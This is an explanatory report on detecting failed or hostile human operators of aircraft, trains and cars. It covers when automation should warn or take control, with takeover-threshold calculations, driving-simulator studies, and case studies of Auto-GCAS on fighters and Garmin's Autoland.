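Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. The pilot flying would then have no colleague beside them to notice if they became incapacitated. The European aviation safety agency therefore commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study whether these "extended minimum-crew operations" could be as safe as flying with two pilots in the cockpit.

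In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) took the 90-second average from the 1971 study as the standard a machine should meet. They concluded that existing sensors were slower and less accurate than a co-pilot, who can notice sweating, pale skin or illogical actions and ask questions. They also expected pilots to reject electrodes and other intrusive sensors. Because a pilot may have little to do during the cruise, they suggested regularly checking that the pilot responds, as a train's alerter does with its driver.

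Another option was for cabin crew to visit the cockpit, for instance every 15 minutes. They would find an unconscious pilot, though perhaps 15 minutes late, and might not notice a mildly confused one. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

Sleep may be the most common problem a monitor has to detect. In the project's simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while only one pilot was at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

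The project's earlier report proposed that a monitor should fail to detect incapacitation no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. If this limit applies to the number of incapacitated pilots missed, a monitor that never detected anything would meet it for sudden, complete incapacitation. The report's upper estimate for such events is about one per million hours, even for pilots aged 55 to 64.

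The limit is much harder to meet for subtle incapacitation. The surveyed pilots reported taking control from a subtly incapacitated colleague about six times per 10,000 flight hours. At that rate, a monitor would have to detect about 98% of cases to meet the limit. The pilots answered from memory, and a few extreme answers may have inflated the average, but even if the rate were ten times lower, the monitor would have to detect more than 80% of cases.

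The researchers concluded that safety equal to that of today's two-pilot flights could not currently be demonstrated. This conclusion may not apply to the monitoring systems that manufacturers were developing, because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of them. *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) argues that these operations would also need a new way of assessing pilots' medical risk, because the 1% rule assumes a second pilot.

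EASA now wants evidence that new cockpit technology makes normal two-pilot flying safer before it considers smaller crews. That order makes sense for testing incapacitation monitors, because the second pilot can confirm correct alarms, reject false ones and report cases the monitor missed.

### How a hostile operator can defeat the evidence

A hostile operator is awake, healthy and motivated to deceive the machine, and can easily fake or block most of the evidence described so far.

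| Evidence | What it can detect | How a hostile operator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedals, alerters and control inputs | Unconsciousness, sometimes sleep | Respond normally or wedge the pedal |
| Cameras | Sleep, distraction, some collapses | Look ahead normally or cover the lens |
| Heart and brain sensors | Cardiac arrest, sleep, possibly some errors | Wear them as usual or take them off |
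| The vehicle's path | Any failure that leads towards danger | Follow the normal route until the last moment or disable the sensors |
| Other people | Any failure they notice | Answer calls normally, lock the door or attack them |

Blocking a sensor can be a warning sign, but an ordinary fault may look the same. If a machine took over every time it lost a camera signal, it could take control from a healthy pilot because of a loose cable. It could instead alert other people and give more weight to any dangerous change in the vehicle's path.

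The vehicle's path is the hardest evidence to fake, because an operator who wants to crash must eventually steer towards something. Disabling the monitoring equipment may be easier, so a system meant to stop hostile operators would need sensors and switches that they could not reach from their seats.

### Ask, wait, warn, act

Much of this evidence justifies checking on the operator but not taking control. In a staged challenge, the machine first prompts the operator to respond, perhaps by pressing a button. If the operator doesn't respond within a short time, the machine gives a stronger warning that others aboard can also notice. If there is still no response, it acts. A train's alerter does this on a timer. A more capable machine could start the challenge when it detected closed eyes or a missing pulse, or when a passenger pressed a button.

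*Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates* (Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly healthy people respond to such a question. Twenty-six volunteers wore smartwatches that gave alarms at random times during the day, and had to tap the screen to cancel each one. The researchers estimated that people would cancel 98.3% of vibrating alarms within 10 seconds, but only 89.4% of those that used sound alone.

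The algorithm with 99.9% specificity would produce about 526 false alarms a year if someone wore the watch continuously, because it makes a new decision every minute. Hup and colleagues calculated that only about nine would remain if the wearer had ten seconds to cancel each alarm. The real figure could be higher, since the volunteers were awake, expected the alarms and could win money for responding quickly.

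The operator's time to respond has to fit into the time left before the danger becomes unavoidable:

detection time + waiting time + time to reach safety < time to impact

During a quiet cruise, a machine could wait a minute for the operator to answer at little risk. A car at 120 km/h covers 333 metres in ten seconds, so a machine might have to start slowing the car while it waits. Once a train has reached the last safe braking point, there is no time to question the driver.

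The response required to end a challenge should depend on why the challenge began. A button press is good evidence that the operator is conscious, so it can reasonably end a challenge that began because the operator's eyes were closed, but it does not make a dangerous path safe. The Philadelphia driver would have pressed the button and kept accelerating, and so would a driver who wanted to derail the train. When a challenge begins because of the path, the operator should have to change the path to end it. A warning such as "50 mph curve in one mile" would have given the Philadelphia driver the fact he was missing, and braking would have shown that he had understood it.

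## When the odds and the costs justify a takeover

Sensors can rarely establish for certain that an operator has failed. Closed eyes or an unplanned descent can have innocent explanations, so designers must decide in advance how strong the evidence has to be before the machine takes control. That threshold depends on how much harm would follow from taking over wrongly and from failing to take over when needed. A mistaken takeover of a train usually causes a delay, so fairly weak evidence can justify one. Locking a pilot out of the controls requires stronger evidence, because everyone aboard could die if the machine then flies badly.

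### The takeover threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the operator has failed, given what the machine has detected. Let *M* be the loss from a missed takeover, which is the harm a failed operator would cause minus any harm that would still happen if the machine took over. Let *F* be the loss from a false takeover, which is the extra harm the machine would cause by taking control from an operator who had not failed. *M* and *F* must be in the same unit, such as expected deaths.

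If the machine leaves the operator in control, the expected avoidable loss is *pM*. If it takes over, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. It should therefore take over when

pM > (1 − p)F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the takeover threshold. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed takeover is 999 times as bad as a false one, the threshold is 0.1%, so the machine should take over even when the operator is almost certainly fine, as long as the probability of failure is above 0.1%.

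*F* depends heavily on how well the machine drives or flies. Suppose that a failed operator always crashes, a healthy one never does, and a takeover ends in a crash with probability *r*. If the loss from a crash is *L*, then *M* = (1 − *r*)*L* and *F* = *rL*. The threshold is then *r*, so the machine should take over whenever the operator is more likely to crash than the machine is.

But failed operators don't always crash. On the Lufthansa flight, the autopilot held a safe course until the captain got back into the cockpit. If a failed operator would crash with probability *c*, the threshold rises to *r*/*c*. For a machine that crashed in one takeover in 1,000, the threshold would be 0.1% if every failure led to a crash, but 10% if only one failure in 100 did.

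*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses the same kind of reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should be responsible for detecting a failure. The method requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both. Having both sets of rates matters when the alternative to a takeover is a second pilot or a train guard, who can also make mistakes.

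### The false-alarm calculation

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the failure is rare enough. As an illustration, suppose that operators fail once per million hours, that a machine detects 99% of failures, and that it also gives one false alarm per 10,000 hours. In 100 million hours there will be 100 failures, and the machine will detect 99 of them. It will also give about 10,000 false alarms. After any one alarm, the probability that the operator has failed is

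99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

That may still be enough for a takeover. If every failure led to a crash, there would be 100 crashes in those 100 million hours without the machine. A machine that acted on every alarm and crashed in one takeover in 1,000 would cause about ten crashes and miss one failure, for a total of about 11. But if it crashed in one takeover in 100, it would cause about 101 crashes, so it would not reduce the total.

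A second sign of failure can make the evidence much stronger. Suppose it appears after practically every failure but in only 1% of cases where the operator is healthy. If the two signs are independent, the second will accompany all 99 correct alarms but only 100 of the 10,000 false ones. When both signs appear, the probability of failure is therefore 99/199, or about 50%.

Two signs are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the operator has failed, knowing about one sign doesn't help predict the other. Often they aren't independent, because a single event other than operator failure can cause both. A healthy crew that has lost cabin pressure will descend fast and may be too busy to answer the radio. A broken radio could explain many unanswered calls, so the fifteenth unanswered call adds much less evidence than the first.

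The table shows how much this matters in the illustration. The last column is the probability that the operator has failed.

| Evidence | Operators who had failed | Healthy operators | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm only | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Second sign, independent of the first | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Second sign also accompanies 20% of false alarms | 99 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Second sign accompanies every false alarm | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |

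A designer who wrongly assumed the signs were independent in the third case would overstate the probability tenfold. It is safer to combine signs with different innocent explanations, such as a missing pulse and a path into the ground.

### Inagaki and Sheridan's model

Inagaki and Sheridan used probability to ask whether a car should warn its driver or act by itself. Their model covers two kinds of mistake, in which the driver either does nothing when the car ahead brakes hard or starts to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind.

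For braking, the computer first judges whether the traffic situation is unsafe (U) or safe (S). If it judges the situation unsafe, it checks whether the driver is taking action (A) or no action (NA). Quotation marks show the computer's judgement, which may be wrong, so P("U"|U) is the probability that it judges the situation unsafe when it really is. If the driver is failing to brake in an unsafe situation, a warning prevents the accident with probability

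P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

where IA means that the driver initiates the necessary action. Automatic braking prevents it with probability

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

A warning differs from automatic braking only in that the driver must also respond. If each of the computer's checks is right 99% of the time and drivers respond properly to 80% of warnings, warnings prevent 78% of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 98%.

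When the road is safe and the driver is rightly not braking, a warning and automatic braking are equally likely to be triggered by mistake, with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA), but mistaken braking does more harm than a mistaken warning. The computer could also overlook that the driver was already braking. Inagaki and Sheridan think this would rarely happen, because a car can easily sense when its brake pedal is pressed, and that if it did happen, the driver would only feel stronger braking than expected.

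For lane changes, the computer reverses the order of its checks. It detects that the driver is about to move over, then checks whether the next lane is clear. A warning or a stiffer steering wheel works only if the driver breaks off the manoeuvre. A car that ignores the driver's steering input works even if he doesn't, so it prevents the most accidents in the model. But the computer has to infer the driver's intention early, for instance from glances in the mirror, and it is more likely to get this wrong than when it senses the driver pressing the brake pedal. Such a mistake may do no harm, because a driver who was not going to turn the wheel may never notice that the car would have resisted him, whereas he would hear an unnecessary warning.

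Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that a machine must sometimes be allowed to take control on its own, because drivers do not always respond to warnings in time. If the computer never made a mistake, acting would prevent at least as many accidents as warning and would never interfere with a driver who was right. A computer that makes mistakes still prevents more accidents by acting, but its false interventions do more harm than false warnings. Their equations do not assign a value to this harm, so they give no threshold for choosing between acting and warning.

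Adding costs to the model gives one. Let *R* be the probability that the operator responds correctly to a warning and *W* the cost of a false warning. The machine should act instead of warning when

p(1 − R)M > (1 − p)(F − W)

An unconscious operator can't respond to a warning and a hostile one won't, so *R* is zero for both. If a false warning also does almost no harm, the basic rule applies to them. For a confused driver who heeds 80% of warnings, taking over adds only a fifth as much benefit, so a low threshold becomes about five times as high. The same machine could therefore reasonably take over from an unconscious driver sooner than from a confused one, provided it can tell them apart.

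The model makes two assumptions that favor the machine. The first is that its two checks fail independently. If each fails 1% of the time, both should fail together only once in 10,000 times, but a fault in a shared computer could make that far more common. The second is that the machine always carries out its decision properly, so the only errors are in detection. This is reasonable for brakes that the manufacturer tests thoroughly, but not for a machine that had to fly and land an airliner, where the threshold may depend on how well it flies.

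### Experiments with warnings and automatic action

In *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, Inagaki and Itoh (2006) tested both kinds of help, spoken warnings and automatic action, on ten students in a moving driving simulator. The students drove at about 80 km/h on a motorway while answering a sum aloud every three seconds, which took some of their attention off the traffic. They drove first without help, then with each kind of help in an order that varied between students.

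In some runs, the student had to leave a closed lane while a faster car was in the blind spot. The automatic system cancelled the student's steering if a collision was likely. In other runs, a faster car cut in and braked hard, and the system applied the brakes.

Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* reports a later experiment on lane changes, in which the steering wheel only became slightly heavier. In the most dangerous of the four traffic situations, all ten trials without help ended in a collision, while four did with a warning and none did with the heavier wheel. The table shows totals across all four situations.

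| Danger and automatic action | Collisions without help | With a warning | With automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change, steering cancelled | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Car cuts in, automatic braking | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Lane change, heavier wheel | 18 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

Both warning and action clearly made the lane changes safer, though some of the improvement in the 2006 experiment may have come from practice, since everyone drove without help first. The evidence that action works better than warning is weaker. With so few drivers, the differences between one collision and three, or two and none, could easily be due to chance. The three collisions with cancelled steering also do not fit the model, in which a perfect computer with full control of the steering prevents every collision. Inagaki and Itoh do not explain these three collisions.

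The students rated having the car cancel the driver's steering as less acceptable than a warning, although they considered it about as effective. They accepted automatic braking as readily as a warning to brake. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) found that drivers accepted automatic action as long as it could not surprise them. Drivers can easily understand why a car brakes for a visible hazard, but if it does not respond to the steering wheel because another car is in the blind spot, they may think it is broken.

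A driver can also misunderstand a gentler intervention. One driver crashed even though the steering wheel had become harder to turn. Itoh suggests that the driver thought this was a response to a car visible in the mirror, when the danger was another car in the blind spot. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai therefore conclude in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (2008) that this kind of help can be less effective if the driver reasons incorrectly, just as a driver can fail to act on a warning.

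Drivers do not always dislike stronger interventions. In a later simulator experiment, Itoh and Inagaki (2012), in *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, found that cancelling the driver's steering prevented more collisions than making the wheel heavier, and drivers accepted it as readily as the other systems. Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, followed 42 drivers through a four-stage simulator experiment over a month. Their system made the wheel stiffer for some hazards and took over the steering for others, such as a car entirely in the blind spot. Collisions fell significantly as soon as drivers had the system, and their trust, understanding and driving improved further with experience and training.

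These results help estimate the benefit of a takeover but not the harm from a mistaken one. The computer made no errors in the 2007 and 2008 experiments, so they cannot show what drivers would do after it had braked for no reason or blocked a safe lane change.

### What waiting gains and loses

A machine that detects signs of trouble can wait before deciding whether to take over. Waiting may provide better evidence, but it may also remove the safest option. An engine failure during take-off is an extreme example. At 140 knots an airliner covers 72 metres of runway every second, and a crew that brakes too late will run off the end. In a probability model of the decision to brake or continue, Inagaki proved that authority should shift between the pilot and the machine depending on the situation, rather than always staying with one of them.

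Better displays can also save time. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) found that showing "Go" or "Abort" after an engine failure improved pilots' decisions. A recommended action leaves the crew less to work out than a fault warning alone.

The choice between acting now and waiting briefly can be put into the same terms as the threshold. Suppose that the machine asks the operator to respond, and takes over if nothing happens. Let *g* be the probability that a healthy operator responds in time, and *D* the amount by which the delay reduces the avoidable loss *M*. Waiting is better when

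(1 − p)gF > pD

The left side is the expected loss that the machine prevents by avoiding false takeovers, and the right side is the expected loss from reaching a failed operator later.

Suppose that *p* is 1% and that a missed takeover does 1,000 times as much harm as a false one. The threshold is then about 0.1%, well below *p*, so the machine should not ignore the alarm. But if healthy people respond as they did in the smartwatch study by Hup and colleagues, they will cancel about 98% of vibrating alarms within ten seconds. The machine should therefore wait ten seconds if the delay would do less than about a tenth of *M*, the harm from a missed takeover. During a quiet cruise, the delay would do almost no harm. If a train is about to pass its last safe braking point, the delay would do as much harm as a missed takeover, so the machine should brake immediately.

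If the operator doesn't respond, the probability of failure rises from 1% to around 34%, because only about 2% of healthy operators would stay silent.

A machine that can act by itself can also wait for better evidence before it intervenes. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a computer will make fewer false interventions if it judges the situation at the last possible moment, but a driver who gets a late warning may not have time to react. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to brake covers 42 metres before the car starts to slow down, and automatic braking does not need most of that distance. Ground-collision systems in fighter aircraft also wait before they intervene.

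A machine can also prepare to intervene before it takes control. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, describes a car that detects its driver repeatedly checking the side mirror before overtaking. Since the driver may be paying less attention to the car ahead, the system readies the emergency brakes. If the car ahead slows sharply, the system brakes at once. Otherwise, it cancels the preparation after the lane change. If the driver was paying attention after all, the preparation does almost no harm, because it does not slow the car.

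### Guesswork about rare events

One objection is that nobody knows the probability of a rare failure accurately enough for this calculation. The objection is serious in the case of hostile pilots, because the few airline crashes on BEA's list are little help in estimating the risk on a particular flight.

But a designer may not need an accurate figure. In the illustration, an alarm raised the probability of failure to about 1%. If the threshold is 0.1%, a takeover is still justified even if failures are almost ten times rarer than assumed. If the threshold is 50%, failures would have to be about 100 times more common before a single alarm justified a takeover. The calculation is useful in both cases because it shows whether the uncertainty affects the decision, but it is least useful when the result is close to the threshold.

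The false-alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate, and is easier to measure. If the machine detected only 82% of failures instead of 99%, the probability that an alarm signalled a real failure would fall only from 0.98% to 0.81%, though more failures would go undetected. Ten times as many false alarms would cut that probability to 0.1%. Engineers can measure false alarms by running the detector on ordinary journeys without letting it take control. About 30,000 hours without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below one per 10,000 hours.

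Ordinary journeys cannot show how well the machine detects hostile operators, and its detection rate could fall once they learned how it worked. Designers should therefore distrust any exact probability given for hostile operators.

### Rights and the people a false takeover harms

An expected-loss calculation counts everything as a loss, including stopping people from doing what they have decided to do. A driver who is wrongly overruled has reason to complain even if nobody is hurt. Inagaki sees no serious concern about a machine that acts when a person is unable to, but he calls it controversial for a machine to prevent a person from doing what they want.

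One reply is to include this complaint in *F*, which raises the threshold. That is convenient, but somebody has to decide how much weight the complaint gets, and a large enough benefit will always outweigh it. Another is to set a separate minimum, for example by requiring the machine's confidence to exceed 50% before it overrides anyone who is conscious. This protects operators better, but on an airliner it would put passengers at greater risk, and they too have a right not to be killed by their pilot. A minimum is easier to defend when the operator endangers nobody else.

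The harder problem is that false takeovers harm people who were not in danger. In the illustration with one crash per 1,000 takeovers, the machine cut crashes from 100 to about 11, but about ten of those 11 were on flights with healthy pilots, and their passengers would have lived without the machine. The best reply is that no passenger knows before boarding which kind of flight it will be, and the machine lowers everyone's risk. This is persuasive if the risks are spread fairly evenly, but weaker for passengers who already have a second pilot, because they gain less from the machine and still bear the risk of a false takeover. Whether people have agreed to that risk is a separate question about authorisation.

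### Operators who rely on the machine

Operators may also become less careful once a machine protects them, in which case the failure rate from before the machine was introduced no longer applies. Itoh describes drivers who began waiting for the alarm before braking, instead of braking when they saw danger. When the alarm failed, they braked much later.

In one of the experiments Itoh reviews, distracted drivers had 12 collisions in 520 trials without an alarm. An early alarm based on stopping distance prevented all of them, but drivers apparently learned to brake when they heard it. An alarm set to each driver's usual braking moment left three collisions and did not noticeably change their habits. The early alarm was safer as long as it worked, so choosing between the two requires estimating how often the early alarm would fail.

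Concern about drivers relying on automation has affected regulation. Itoh noted in 2008 that Japan prohibited emergency braking designed to avoid a crash altogether and allowed manufacturers to use it only to reduce the damage. Inagaki argued that this concern was exaggerated for emergency systems. Drivers who rely on cruise control gain time to relax or look for their turning, but an emergency brake works for only a few seconds, so relying on it gains them almost nothing and risks their lives. They also rarely see it work, so they have little reason to develop trust in it.

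Inagaki's argument is plausible for emergency brakes in cars, but it depends on people weighing the benefits sensibly, which a tired driver may not do. It also applies less well to a system that runs throughout the journey, such as the positive train control that some American crews appeared to rely on too much.

How much carelessness would cancel the benefit depends on how many failures the machine catches. If it catches a share *d* of them and operators fail *k* times as often as before, the number of uncaught failures falls only while

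k(1 − d) < 1

If we ignore false takeovers, a machine that catches 99% of failures would still reduce accidents unless operators failed more than 100 times as often as they did without it. One that catches half would increase accidents if the failure rate more than doubled. The danger is greatest where operators expect protection but the machine catches almost no failures, as when a train approaches standing equipment at restricted speed. Any loss of care there means more collisions.

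## Aircraft that recover or land themselves

Two systems in service can take control of an aircraft whose pilot has stopped flying it safely. Auto-GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system on American fighters, pulls the aircraft away from the ground and then gives control back. It has saved more than a dozen pilots. Garmin's Autoland, for light aircraft and small business jets, keeps control until the aircraft has landed and stopped. It has landed one aircraft in a real emergency, and the pilots aboard were conscious. The pilot can cancel either system, so both are much better suited to incapacitated and confused pilots than to hostile ones.

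### A pull-up at the last moment

Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns, because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. They can also lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a working aircraft hit the ground. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

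The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a profile of the ground ahead, which it builds from stored elevation data. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, if the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot then has control again.

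The hard pull allows the system to wait. An aircraft diving at speed *v* and angle *γ* that pulls up at *n* g loses roughly this much height before it levels off:

h ≈ v²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and 1 g of the *n* g pull only supports the aircraft's weight. At 400 knots in a 45-degree dive, the aircraft loses about 320 metres of height in a 5 g pull and almost 1,300 metres in a 2 g pull, so a system limited to 2 g would have to intervene much earlier. Rolling upright takes more time and height in both cases.

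To find out how late the system should act, test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers turned the results into a "nuisance budget", the period between when a pilot would no longer find an automatic pull-up annoying and when the hardest possible pull-up would only just clear the ground. Pilots' tolerance turned out to depend on the time left rather than on height above the ground, which earlier designs had used.

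The time available is short. If it were 1.5 seconds, for example, an aircraft at 400 knots would cover about 310 metres. Any errors in the aircraft's position, the stored terrain and the predicted path would have to fit within that margin.

### Why avoiding the collision comes last

The designers gave Auto-GCAS three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
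3. Avoid a collision with the ground.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks recovering the aircraft last among the system's priorities, below avoiding nuisance, even though recovery is its purpose. This is because fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and they can turn Auto-GCAS off. If it kept interrupting them, many would switch it off, and it could not save them when they blacked out.

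Earlier systems only sounded warnings. Lyons and colleagues report that these systems gave false alarms, which made pilots trust them less. A disoriented pilot who did respond might also pull the wrong way. Civil pilots have similar trouble with terrain warnings. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study for the FAA, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) found that pilots of light aircraft often ignore or disable systems that give too many warnings.

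Under this ranking, the system waits until the last moment to take over, which leaves little room for error. The designers accepted this because each false takeover interrupts the pilot and makes the pilot more likely to switch off the protection for every later flight.

### The pilots it has saved

On 5 May 2016, a foreign trainee with the call sign Ocho was practising air combat over the American Southwest with the Arizona Air National Guard. He rolled, pulled into a turn and lost consciousness. He told Thuloweit that his vision usually narrowed first under high acceleration, but that day he had no warning. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, radioed "recover" several times from another F-16.

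Auto-GCAS had already begun rolling the aircraft upright when Ocho regained consciousness. He saw the ground approaching fast and pulled up himself, which added to the automatic recovery, but he was still confused. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* reports that he later told NASA engineers, "I think I'm waking up from my bed," and estimates that he needed perhaps 30 seconds to bring the aircraft under control. He had far less time than that before he would have hit the ground, so waking up would probably not have saved him without Auto-GCAS.

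Auto-GCAS cannot land the aircraft, so the pilot still has to do that. If the pilot in this case had never woken up, the system would have prevented a crash only for as long as the aircraft could fly.

Published totals of pilots and aircraft saved vary by source. In December 2026 Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's description of the system gives the same numbers alongside plans for 2019 and 2020, so the figures may be out of date. The Air Force Safety Center's 2022 total was higher, at 15 people, because it included three F-22 pilots as well as those from 11 F-16s, according to The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022).

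The Safety Center regards all three F-22 cases as saves, but Lockheed Martin's developers were sure of only one. The pilots all landed safely, and the disagreement is over whether they would have done so without the automatic recovery. Ocho's case is easier to judge because he was unconscious when the recovery began.

### Crashes it does not prevent

The Air Force expects Auto-GCAS to prevent 98% of F-16 collisions with the ground. If these collisions cause 75% of pilot deaths, the system could prevent about 73% of all F-16 pilot deaths. The estimate comes from past crashes. Air Combat Command also reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure, so its failure rate in similar conditions is very likely below 0.2%. But engineers chose those conditions, and a real emergency may involve an error in the terrain data or an aircraft too slow to climb.

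No recovery system can prevent some accidents, such as when a pilot flies into a narrow valley with too little speed or height to get out. The totals of pilots saved leave out any crashes of aircraft that had the system, so they cannot be used to calculate its success rate in service.

Many fighters have had to wait for the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). Taiwan's F-16Vs did not yet have it when one crashed into the sea in January 2026. Taiwan then wrote to the chief of staff of the US Air Force, asking to speed up the work, and in July the Americans released new flight-control software for testing, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Israel has ordered the system for its F-16s, and the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

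The F-16 received Auto-GCAS early because computers already move its control surfaces. The Air Force Research Laboratory could therefore add the system mainly as software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An aircraft with mechanical controls would need more new equipment.

### What pilots think of it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base and interviewed each for 20 to 60 minutes. The pilots said they trusted Auto-GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, and its wings-level 5 g pull-up was the same recovery they had learned. Two arrows on the head-up display move toward each other as the aircraft nears the point of an automatic pull-up, so the takeover does not surprise the pilot.

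These pilots were unusually well informed, and several of the researchers worked for organisations that had developed the system. Pilots in ordinary squadrons are a better test. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues spent a year interviewing F-16 pilots about the system. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* uses a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots. Those who thought Auto-GCAS was easy to use were also more likely to think it useful, but the relationship was only moderate, which seems reasonable for a system that pilots hardly have to operate.

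Pilots could also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might fly more aggressively if they believed it would always save them, and that the arrows could help them judge how close to the ground they could go. The 98% estimate is based on crashes from before pilots had the system, so it may be too high for pilots who use it to fly lower.

### An aircraft that lands itself

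Autoland is designed for a case that Auto-GCAS does not handle, in which the pilot does not recover. A passenger can start it by pressing a button. It can also start by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). The Epic E1000 AX, a single-engine turboprop, has buttons in several places in the cabin, so a passenger does not have to reach past a collapsed pilot.

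Autoland chooses an airport by comparing runway length, distance, terrain, weather and remaining fuel. It plans a route around high ground and bad weather, broadcasts messages to air traffic control and informs the passengers. According to *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification* (Ryan, 2026), it then flies the approach, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. The shutdown protects passengers, who may climb out near a propeller.

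A pilot can cancel Autoland by pressing the autopilot disconnect button on the controls or the autopilot key on the panel. This lets pilots take back control if they have recovered or never needed help, for example because a passenger activated Autoland in a panic.

Autoland also depends on other people and equipment. Its airport criteria don't cover vehicles on the runway, so controllers have to clear the runway and keep other aircraft away. The system controls the aircraft through the autopilot and, on the Epic, an automatic throttle. A fault that disabled either could leave it unable to land.

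Garmin first obtained certification for Autoland in May 2020, on the Piper M600. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft across over 15 models had it, including nearly 250 that received it after delivery. The four models approved in 2026 include the first twin-engine jets with Autoland, Embraer's Phenom 300EV and the HondaJet Elite II. The other two, the Epic and the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, are single-engine turboprops. Garmin expects approval for three Cessna Citation jets and the Beechcraft Denali in 2027.

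### The first real activation

*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation of Autoland in a real emergency. On 20 December 2025, the system landed a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The aircraft had flown from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers.

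Early reports, including AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, said the pilot was incapacitated. The aircraft's automated radio messages had announced this, but official statements did not confirm it. The FAA stated that the aircraft landed at about 2:20 pm after the pilot lost communication with controllers, and that the emergency system had been activated, but did not specify who or what activated it. The FAA statement, quoted in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, does not mention the pilots' health. Garmin's statement, in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (Thurber, 2025), confirms only the activation and the landing.

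Buffalo River Aviation, which managed the aircraft, gave the fullest account. The King Air suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. An automatic emergency descent began, and the pilots then let Autoland continue, according to Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025). AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the company called this decision a "conservative judgment" and that neither pilot was incapacitated.

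The company has an interest in showing that its crew stayed in control, so a finding by the NTSB, which opened an inquiry, would be stronger evidence. The pressure failure, at least, is plausible, because the next day a crew flew the King Air to Oklahoma City at only 11,000 feet, low enough to breathe without a pressurised cabin.

If the company's account is right, the machine took control from two pilots who could have flown the aircraft themselves. The intervention was still sensible, because a loss of pressure at 23,000 feet can soon make pilots unconscious, and they might not notice their judgement getting worse. The event showed that Autoland could complete a landing in a real emergency, but it did not test whether the system can recognise an incapacitated pilot. One landing is also weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time could easily have succeeded once.

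One activation in more than five years does not mean that the system rarely works when needed. Rutten and colleagues' upper estimate for sudden, complete incapacitation was about one case per million flight hours. At that rate, 2,500 aircraft each flying 200 hours a year would have about one case every two years, and far fewer aircraft had Autoland for most of the period. Private pilots may collapse more often than the professionals in that estimate, but evidence will still accumulate slowly.

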